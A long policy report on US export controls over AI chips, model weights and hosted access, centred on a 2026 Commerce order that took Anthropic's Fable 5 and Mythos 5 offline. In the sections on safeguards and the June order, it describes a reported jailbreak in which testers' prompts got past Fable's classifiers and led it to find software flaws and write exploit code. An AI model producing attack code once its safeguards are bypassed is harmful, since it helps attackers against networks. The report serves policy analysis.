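# Export controls on access to AI models, and the conditions for lifting them

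## What an export control can cover in an AI system

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026).

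The order was an export control, which is a law or order that requires government permission before a listed item, or a transaction involving a listed user or use, may cross a border or reach a foreign person. The United States has had such controls in their modern form since 1940, when Congress let the president restrict exports of military equipment (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). Until June 2026 nobody had enforced one against the use of an AI model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, and users typed questions and got answers over the internet. It is not obvious what is exported in that arrangement, and the answer depends on which part of the system one considers.

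### When an exporter needs a license

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on "dual-use" goods and technology, meaning those with both civil and military uses. (The State Department licenses weapons, and the Treasury runs sanctions.) BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes these regulations and has no expiry date. The previous statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the system going for years by declaring a national emergency, as Fergusson and colleagues explain.

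A license is BIS's permission for a controlled export. ECRA, as published by GovInfo, lets the government attach conditions to a license and later suspend or revoke it. A license requirement differs from a ban because it bars a transaction only until BIS permits it. The difference is small for some transactions, because the rules require officials to start from a presumption of denial.

*Part 736* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which sets out the general prohibitions, lets people export without a license unless a rule affirmatively requires one. Nearly everything American is "subject to the EAR", including every item inside the United States and every US-made item anywhere in the world, but that phrase only defines what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may regulate.

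An export control can work in two main ways. The older and more familiar kind uses a list. An exporter finds the item's classification number on the Commerce Control List and checks it against a chart of countries. The result depends on the item and the destination, not on what the buyer plans to do with the item.

An end-use control requires a license because of how an item will be used or who will use it, and it can apply to items that are on no control list. It applies only if the exporter knows about the forbidden use or user, but the regulations define knowledge broadly. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's glossary, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it from a person's willful avoidance of the facts.

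Section 744.22 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, requires a license for anything subject to the EAR that an exporter knows is headed for military intelligence in China, Russia and a handful of other countries. It also lets BIS notify an individual company, through an is-informed letter, that specific exports now need a license because the risk of such a use is unacceptable. BIS can send these letters without first making a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes them as a fairly regular tool for restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often followed by public restrictions. The June order was also an is-informed letter, but far broader than earlier ones.

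This route appeals to governments facing a new technology because officials can act in a day, without first writing a technical definition that covers the dangerous product and excludes the rest. But the control then depends on who the customer is. A chipmaker can ask its few large customers what they intend, which is harder for a company with a very large number of online accounts.

### Four kinds of export

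The word "export" covers more than shipping. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the chapter on scope, defines four transactions that matter for AI:

- **Export:** sending an item out of the United States in any manner. A firm in Texas ships a server to Paris, or emails a design file there.
- **Reexport:** sending an item from one foreign country to another. The Paris buyer sells the server on to Dubai.
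- **In-country transfer:** a change of user or use within one foreign country. The Paris buyer gives the server to a weapons laboratory in Lyon.
- **Deemed export:** releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The Texas firm shows unpublished chip designs to an Indian engineer in its own office.

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the June order, he went through the whole family. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, which ended the license requirement on the models for all four transactions and for a close relative, the deemed reexport. (That is the same release made abroad, to a national of some third country.)

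Under these rules, anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee is a foreign person, and so is any entity not organized under US law. The regulations use "foreign national" to mean the same thing. Until the Indian engineer in Texas gets a green card, the law treats showing her the designs as an export to her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Once she has it, she is no longer a foreign person, and the firm can show her the designs without exporting them.

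Whether a deemed export has occurred depends on whether there was a "release". Under Part 734, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives technology or source code in a spoken or written exchange. Releasing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, does not count as a deemed export. For encrypted files, the rules depend much more on who can read them than on where they are. Sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. Handing over the password, knowing that this will let someone read controlled technology without authorization, requires the same permission as handing over the technology.

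### Five layers of an AI system

An export control can apply to an AI system at five points. They differ in what is transferred, who can observe the transfer, and whether it can be reversed.

| Layer | What moves | Who can observe it | Can it be taken back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hardware | Seller, shipper, customs, data center | Only by seizure or with the holder's cooperation |
| Rented computing power | The customer's code and data go in, results come out | The data center operator, at least as to account and volume | The operator can end the rental, but the customer keeps what it has made |
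| Model weights | A file | Possibly only the sender and the receiver | No |
| Hosted access | Prompts in, answers out | The provider | Yes, within minutes, as to future use |
| Individual outputs | Text, code or images | The provider and the user | No |

Chips are the easiest layer of an AI system to control through export law. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on the effects of restricting AI models, argues that hardware controls work reasonably well when the object is material and traceable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the chip controls assume somebody can check the end use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted parties from getting the same computing power through the cloud, but provide no means of doing so. The controls also don't recover chips that have already been delivered, though the government can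 still restrict future shipments. In guidance of May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told bona fide data center operators who otherwise follow the rules that they did not have to cease their ongoing operations.

A customer who rents computing power uses the chips remotely while the chips stay where they are. Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could rent time on one in a third country. BIS partly closed this gap in November 2026. The new rule is an end-use control on the hardware, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, and does not classify renting as an export. Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China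 or another country under a US arms embargo.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. *The Open-Weight Paradox* likens weights to encryption software rather than centrifuges, because anyone can distribute the file instantly. Copies work as well as the original, and no one can confirm that all of them have been deleted, so a control on weights can only work before they are released. The EAR also exempt published information and software, which on its face would put openly downloadable weights outside the controls. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule adding a list entry for the weights of certain advanced models. It stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the entry.

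Hosted access means using a model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. Unlike with exported weights, the provider handles each request, can keep a record of it, and can shut the service down in minutes. This ease of withdrawal makes hosted access the safest layer to release, but also an uncomfortable one to depend on. Allied governments noticed this in June, when, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*, businesses and government users in allied countries lost the two models without warning or contractual remedy. Hosted access also fits poorly with the terms of export law. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that the regulations developed around discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, whereas a model that anyone can call at any hour is a continuous service.

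Many of a model's safeguards also belong to this layer. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous. The provider runs it alongside the main model, so a person who has the weights can leave it out. The provider can also turn it off. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when British and American government testers compared the cyber skills of leading models in July 2026, they ran the closed American models without such system-level safeguards to see the most the models could do. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards while they are on. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. A reported jailbreak of Fable 5, which the government considered grave and Anthropic considered minor, set off the June order.

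The fifth layer is the model's outputs. Most of what a model writes is not subject to the EAR because it falls outside the regulations' definition of "technology." But that definition includes information necessary for the development, production or use of other goods, software or technology. Rozenshtein says this arguably covers some answers, such as ones that would help an adversary mount a cyberattack. A control on outputs would be the narrowest of the five and perhaps the most sensible, since it would target the dangerous information itself. It would also require someone to identify a controlled answer before the user reads it. The classifier is meant to do this, but a successful jailbreak means that it or another safeguard has failed.

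Access to one layer can expose part of another through distillation, which trains one model on the answers of another and so copies some of its ability without its weights. A rival sends a hosted model a vast number of questions and uses the replies as training material. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. Each reply reveals little, but together the replies can transfer part of what the weights contain. Hoefer makes the general point that a capability, once it has spread, cannot be "un-exported". Revoking hosted access therefore stops further use but does not recover what the user has already learned or copied.

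### A French engineer in California

Suppose a French citizen lives in San Francisco on a work visa. She has no green card, so she is a foreign person.

In her first job she works for an AI developer and has a copy of its unpublished weights. This is the easiest case for export law. The Harvard Law Review essay says access to weights is probably a release of technology, and Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for the government's powers. If so, her employer has made a deemed export to France, although neither she nor the file has left California. The employer does not need a license for that reason alone, because the list entry for weights is gone and France is not one of the countries in section 744.22. The requirement has to come from something like an is-informed letter, such as the June letter that imposed it for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that this kind of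 control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

Next she leaves that job and becomes an ordinary customer, sending prompts to the hosted model. She sees its answers but never the weights, source code or design. If a release requires that something reveal the technology to her, it is hard to say what has done so, and lawyers dispute whether any export has occurred. The June letter treated her access as an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, calls that position novel. If the model wrote her a working attack on a company's network, the government could also argue that this particular answer was an export. Her American neighbor could receive the same text without a deemed export. If he took it to Paris on his laptop, the question would arise for him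 too, because sending or taking technology out of the country is an export regardless of the carrier's nationality.

Finally, she founds a company and rents chips in a Malaysian data center to train her own model. The November rule depends on which company gets the computing power, not on her nationality, and it does not cover a California startup with no foreign parent. If a Shanghai firm owned the startup and the computing power on offer passed the rule's threshold, the chip supplier would need a license before sending the chips to that data center, even if every engineer on the project were American. When training ends, she downloads the weights and is back in her earlier position, holding a file of weights in California.

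## From chips to model weights, 2022 to 2025

The founder in San Francisco ended up with a file of model weights that no entry on the Commerce Control List covers. BIS removed the entry for model weights in November 2026. That entry had extended to weights a policy that started with hardware.

### Why the controls started with chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. Few companies can design these chips, and fewer can make them. Somebody also has to sell, ship and install each chip, so a government can count them. Researchers and ideas cross borders much more easily. Small leaks are tolerable because a few smuggled chips are not enough to train a leading model.

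The United States restricted these chips in October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. BIS also said that controls based on the seller's knowledge of the end use had lost much of their effect, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian and defense companies and makes it harder to tell what an item is for. The new list-based control required a license to export any sufficiently fast chip to China, whoever the buyer was, and BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial.

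A chip had to meet two criteria to be on the list. First, the number of operations it could perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers reaches this threshold exactly (600 × 8 = 4,800), and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This speed matters because training spreads the work over many chips, which constantly share their results.

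The controls covered a chip only if its computing speed and the speed of its connection to other chips both reached set thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid them by slowing only the connection. Nvidia did this with the A800, a version of its A100 chip for the Chinese market, whose connection ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the entry, dropping the connection test and keeping the first measure, now called total processing performance. It also added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The strictest category covered chips with a total of at least 4,800, or with a total of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second category covered somewhat weaker chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, these had either a total between 2,400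 and 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to below 5.92, or a total of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to below 5.92. BIS said it made the changes because chips under the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

The density measure addresses a different workaround, buying a larger number of smaller chips. A chip with a total of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimeters is well under the 4,800 threshold, but three of them together are well over it. Because the chip's density is about 6.7, the revised rule still puts it in the strictest category.

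The 2023 revision also required licenses for exports to more countries, to make it harder for chips to reach China through a third country. It applied the presumption of denial to companies headquartered in China even when the chips were going elsewhere. Some companies had complained that the 2022 rule took effect too fast for anyone to understand it. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

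### The entry for model weights

Chip controls make it harder to train a model, but a country without enough chips could still buy or steal a trained model's weights and run them on far less hardware. In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to prevent this with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15.

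The new list entry, numbered 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. A closed model is one whose weights are not publicly available. Exporting covered weights to any country required a license.

Engineers usually estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

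operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token in training. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterward takes about four more.

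Training a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the rule covered such a model. A model with 3 × 10^11 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens fell outside the rule because its training takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of the threshold. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time, so the entry targeted the next generation.

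Open weights were exempt, however large the model. A developer therefore needed a license to send its closed weights to one company in Brazil, but not to publish them for everybody. If a company trained an open model further in private, the new weights were controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. For example, if the open model took 2 × 10^26 operations and the company added 3 × 10^25, the new weights stayed exempt, because the extra training exceeded the fixed threshold but not 25% of the total, which was 5.75 × 10^25.

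The exemption also covered the weights of any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published model. There was little point in restricting a model when an equally good substitute could be downloaded. But this meant that anyone who published a strong enough model, including a Chinese company, could loosen the American control.

### Why training compute is an imperfect measure

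BIS called the number of operations used to train a model a "reasonable proxy" for its performance, according to Perkins Coie. A developer can also estimate the number before training starts, and two engineers with the same records will get about the same answer. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, and the results depend on who does the testing and how hard they try.

The proxy gets worse when developers change how they build models. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion at a time, and trains on the same 2 × 10^13 tokens as before, needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is a twentieth of the earlier figure and far below the threshold, although its weights file is just as big. Better data and training methods also let developers train more capable models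 with the same computation, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Distillation can give a small model some of the skills of a large one. A model can also often solve harder problems if it uses more computation to answer, and the training total excludes that computation.

The total compute used in training also doesn't show what a model learned. BIS's example of a dangerous system was a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. Such a model could be much smaller than a general-purpose one, and a threshold based on size would then miss it. I think the threshold is best understood as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but 4E091 used it to decide whether an export needed a license.

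### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) covered both chips and model weights, and it treated customers differently depending on which of three country groups they came from. The most favored group included the United States and 18 partners.

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Covered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | The United States and 18 partners, such as Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No license for companies based there, if they certify how they will use the chips | No license for companies based there, if they store the weights securely |
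| Middle group | Everyone else, such as India, Poland, Switzerland and Brazil | License, usually granted up to a national cap | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Embargoed group | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia | License, with a presumption of denial | License, with a presumption of denial |

The cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, which Perkins Coie puts at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its cap by giving the US government certain assurances. Orders of up to about 1,700 such chips per customer per year needed no license.

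Large cloud companies from allied countries could apply for a general approval to build data centers in any country not under embargo. They could place at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied countries, and at most 7% in any single non-allied country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

For weights, the license exception depended mainly on where a company had its headquarters. An American company could store its covered weights in its own data center in Brazil, but a Brazilian company could not get a copy without a license, which BIS expected to refuse. The rule also exempted releases to permanent employees of companies from the allied group, so the French engineer from the earlier example could have kept working on her American employer's weights without a license. The June 2026 letter, by contrast, covered Anthropic's foreign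 staff.

The exception for weights came with security requirements that were to start in January 2026. The data center had to meet the US government's standards for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Companies had to vet anyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government or military of an embargoed country.

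The rule also required companies to monitor every interface through which someone might reach the weights, directly or indirectly. Any interface fast enough to leak all the weights within six months had to be narrow and well defined, such as one for asking the model questions. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes in total, this stricter requirement would start at about 127 kilobytes a second.

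The rule also applied to weights produced abroad. If a foreign data center used chips that were subject to the EAR, any covered model trained there was subject to the EAR too. A Swiss laboratory that trained such a model in Zurich on American chips would have needed a US license to send the closed weights to a customer in Portugal, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The United States could thus use its chip controls to claim authority over a model because of the hardware used to train it.

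### The rescission of May 2025

The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the agency as also calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start.

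The other main reason was diplomatic. BIS argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* also describes considerable pushback from US allies. This is understandable, since only 10 of the 27 members of the European Union were in the allied group. Germany could buy chips freely, while Poland, its neighbor and a fellow NATO member, faced a cap. The rule's defenders could answer that a cap limits how many chips smugglers can divert through any one country, and that governments could raise their caps by offering assurances. But friendly countries would still have had to negotiate for something their neighbors already had.

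The rule remained in the regulations after the announcement. In March 2026 BIS withdrew a draft that would have rescinded parts of it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Two months later the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The department formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The regulations therefore still contained a control designed for model weights, with an exception for allied companies, when the department wrote to Anthropic in June, but the department used an is-informed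 letter instead.

The chip controls from before 2025 also stayed in force (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025), as did the government's underlying powers. ECRA still lets BIS add items to the control list, so BIS could write a new entry for weights without new legislation. BIS also kept its end-use controls and its power to send is-informed letters, neither of which depended on the Diffusion Rule.

### Why the rule left hosted users alone

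Even if fully enforced, the entry for weights, 4E091, would not have affected ordinary users of a hosted model. It required a license to export, reexport or transfer the weights, which those users never receive. A student in São Paulo could have used a covered American model without anyone exporting its weights. So could a student in Shanghai, if the provider accepted her as a customer and no other control, such as sanctions, prohibited it.

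BIS had considered this kind of access and chosen not to restrict it. Its guidelines for approved data centers abroad specified that they could offer access to AI models through a programming interface, unless the government placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources inside the United States. Under the security requirements, a narrow interface counted as a protection because it let customers use a model without direct access to its weights.

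## The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Seventeen months after BIS chose not to restrict hosted users, the Commerce Department issued an order that caused all of them to lose access to two models. The published letter, public statements and later testimony to Congress document much of what happened between June 9 and July 1, 2026. But most of what outsiders know about the phone calls that led to the order comes from unnamed people on either side, who had reasons to favor their own account.

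### One model, two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of vetted partners for defensive work under a program called Project Glasswing. Anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would therefore have had something close to Mythos.

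Anthropic had already said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release. An earlier version of Mythos, launched in April, could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Anthropic first gave it to 12 American companies, then to about 40 more. It later gave the government a list of 111 more organizations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it.

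Then trust began to break down. Citing the Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 more organizations, and that officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. Other outlets named the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The White House told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this incident. A source close to the company said Anthropic had cut the firm off without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was released. If so, officials were considering controls before anyone had reported a jailbreak of Fable.

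Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company made a weaker claim, telling Axios that Anthropic had told officials about the release several times and they had not objected. Anthropic did not legally need approval. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

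Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable and found prompts that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic has confirmed this. How the finding reached the White House is less certain. According to two people familiar with Amazon, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models.

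At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon would say only that governments often ask for its advice on security. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, declined to confirm Jassy's role when a House committee asked about it in July. He testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

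Anthropic's main public record of June 12 is its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which it published that night. The rest of the day's timeline comes mostly from unnamed sources.

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable | Unnamed official, in Axios |
| 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Unnamed Anthropic source, in Axios |
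| 5:21 p.m. | The letter arrives | Public statement by Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Press reports, in line with Anthropic's announcement that night |

On this timetable, the 90 minutes were a deadline for Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, though people often describe them as notice of the order. The deadline would have expired at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the letter came. The letter took effect immediately, so it gave no notice.

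The official's account of hours of talks seems to contradict the Anthropic source, who told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat. Both could be right if the morning calls were about a flaw in a product and officials first mentioned a national security threat at 1 p.m.

### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and addressed it to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Bloomberg published it on June 16. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a News Times copy of Bloomberg's syndicated reporting, quotes the main demand: "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license". Anthropic needed the license before any export, reexport, in-country transfer or deemed export of either model to any destination or foreign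 person, anywhere in the world.

Anthropic, not its customers, was responsible for complying with the order. The company had to apply through BIS's online licensing system, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or ending it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

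Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is the part of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald). The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, is the military-intelligence rule. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models.

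He did not give the evidence for that risk. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter did not identify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also finds it odd that Lutnick used a rule about a few named countries to restrict people from every country. Lawyers disagree about whether either provision covers hosted use.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. At the July hearing, Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that an is-informed letter did not need such a review.

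### Why everyone lost access

The combined terms of the order led to the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though Lutnick's letter did not require it. An American in Ohio could lawfully have kept using Fable.

The license requirement covered everyone outside the United States, regardless of nationality, and every foreign person inside it. Anthropic could have excluded most of the first group by blocking foreign internet connections, but not the second. A German student in Boston and her American roommate may share an internet connection, and Anthropic could not tell them apart by their prompts. To serve only the American, it needed to know their nationalities, and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

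It also had no time to build one, because the order took effect immediately. Licenses were impractical too, since Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and BIS would have had to approve foreign access before it could continue. Anthropic risked prosecution if it let a single foreigner through, but cutting off Americans did not violate the order, so the company cut off everyone.

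Mythos 5 also became unavailable, although Anthropic knew each of its partners by name. This was probably because those partners employ foreigners. Mayer Brown notes that when the department loosened the order two weeks later, it specifically exempted the foreign employees of approved partners.

Officials may have used the rule about foreigners as a legal means of taking the model off the market. According to a reporter's post carried by the aggregator Backlist, Amodei told Lutnick on a call that Friday, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point". Only one outlet reported the exchange, but it is consistent with the administration's public account, in which officials had already asked Anthropic to withdraw the model if the company would not fix it.

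The license requirement also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Many of the people who work on its models were born abroad, and those who were foreign nationals could no longer lawfully use the two models at work. In a letter on June 26, the department exempted them from the requirement for Mythos 5 but left the requirement for Fable 5 in place.

The order affected government agencies and companies in South Korea that had only just joined Glasswing, Park (2026) reported in *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. The order also shut out the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi highlighted this loss, which left one fewer experienced tester to examine the flaw.

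The British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable, though they had had it for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it. Politicians abroad worried more about future restrictions. In *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, argued that AI is now as essential as electricity, and that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory".

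The order also hurt American customers. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose startup that makes AI tools for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23. According to TechSpot, the company said each day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had already signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

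### Eighteen days

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. On Wednesday, with the models still offline, Amodei and President Trump were in the same room at the G7 summit in France. The next day Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and develop a way to judge future jailbreaks.

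Lutnick first eased the restrictions on June 26, in a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations on an attached list. He wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned before Fable 5. This sequence makes sense if the main worry was who could use the model, because Mythos went only to selected organizations and Fable went to the public.

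Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites an unnamed official as saying that one agency head after another approved the changes. On June 30, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented".

Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1, but Mythos returned more gradually. When announcing the end of the controls, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners at home and abroad, even though it no longer needed a license to serve them.

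### The government's account

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account of the order on X on June 13. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, saying the problem was not serious, so the administration "reluctantly" imposed the export control. He wrote that Anthropic had always claimed to put safety first, but here it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (quoted in Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

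Sacks also argued that, since Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, a bypass that let people operate it had to be serious. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reproduces the opening of his post, where he says he had spoken with people inside and outside government and was setting out what he believed to be true. His account is therefore on the record but at least partly secondhand.

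Officials had a reasonable case for acting on what they knew that Friday. Anthropic had said publicly that the underlying model was dangerous without safeguards, and its own investor had just found a way around some of them. Officials could not be sure how much more other people could do with the technique. The government could let Anthropic turn a hosted model back on later, unlike an attack on a bank or a power grid, which would be irreversible. If Amodei really had refused even to pause, officials had few quick options left.

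Unnamed officials added that they had pleaded with the company for hours. According to Politico, Bessent told Amodei on one call that the decision was bad. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

But officials gave several reasons for the order. Sacks said it was a jailbreak, and that the restriction could end once Anthropic had fixed it. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. One person told Albergotti that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised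 Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak, and that the company prohibits use of its products from inside China.

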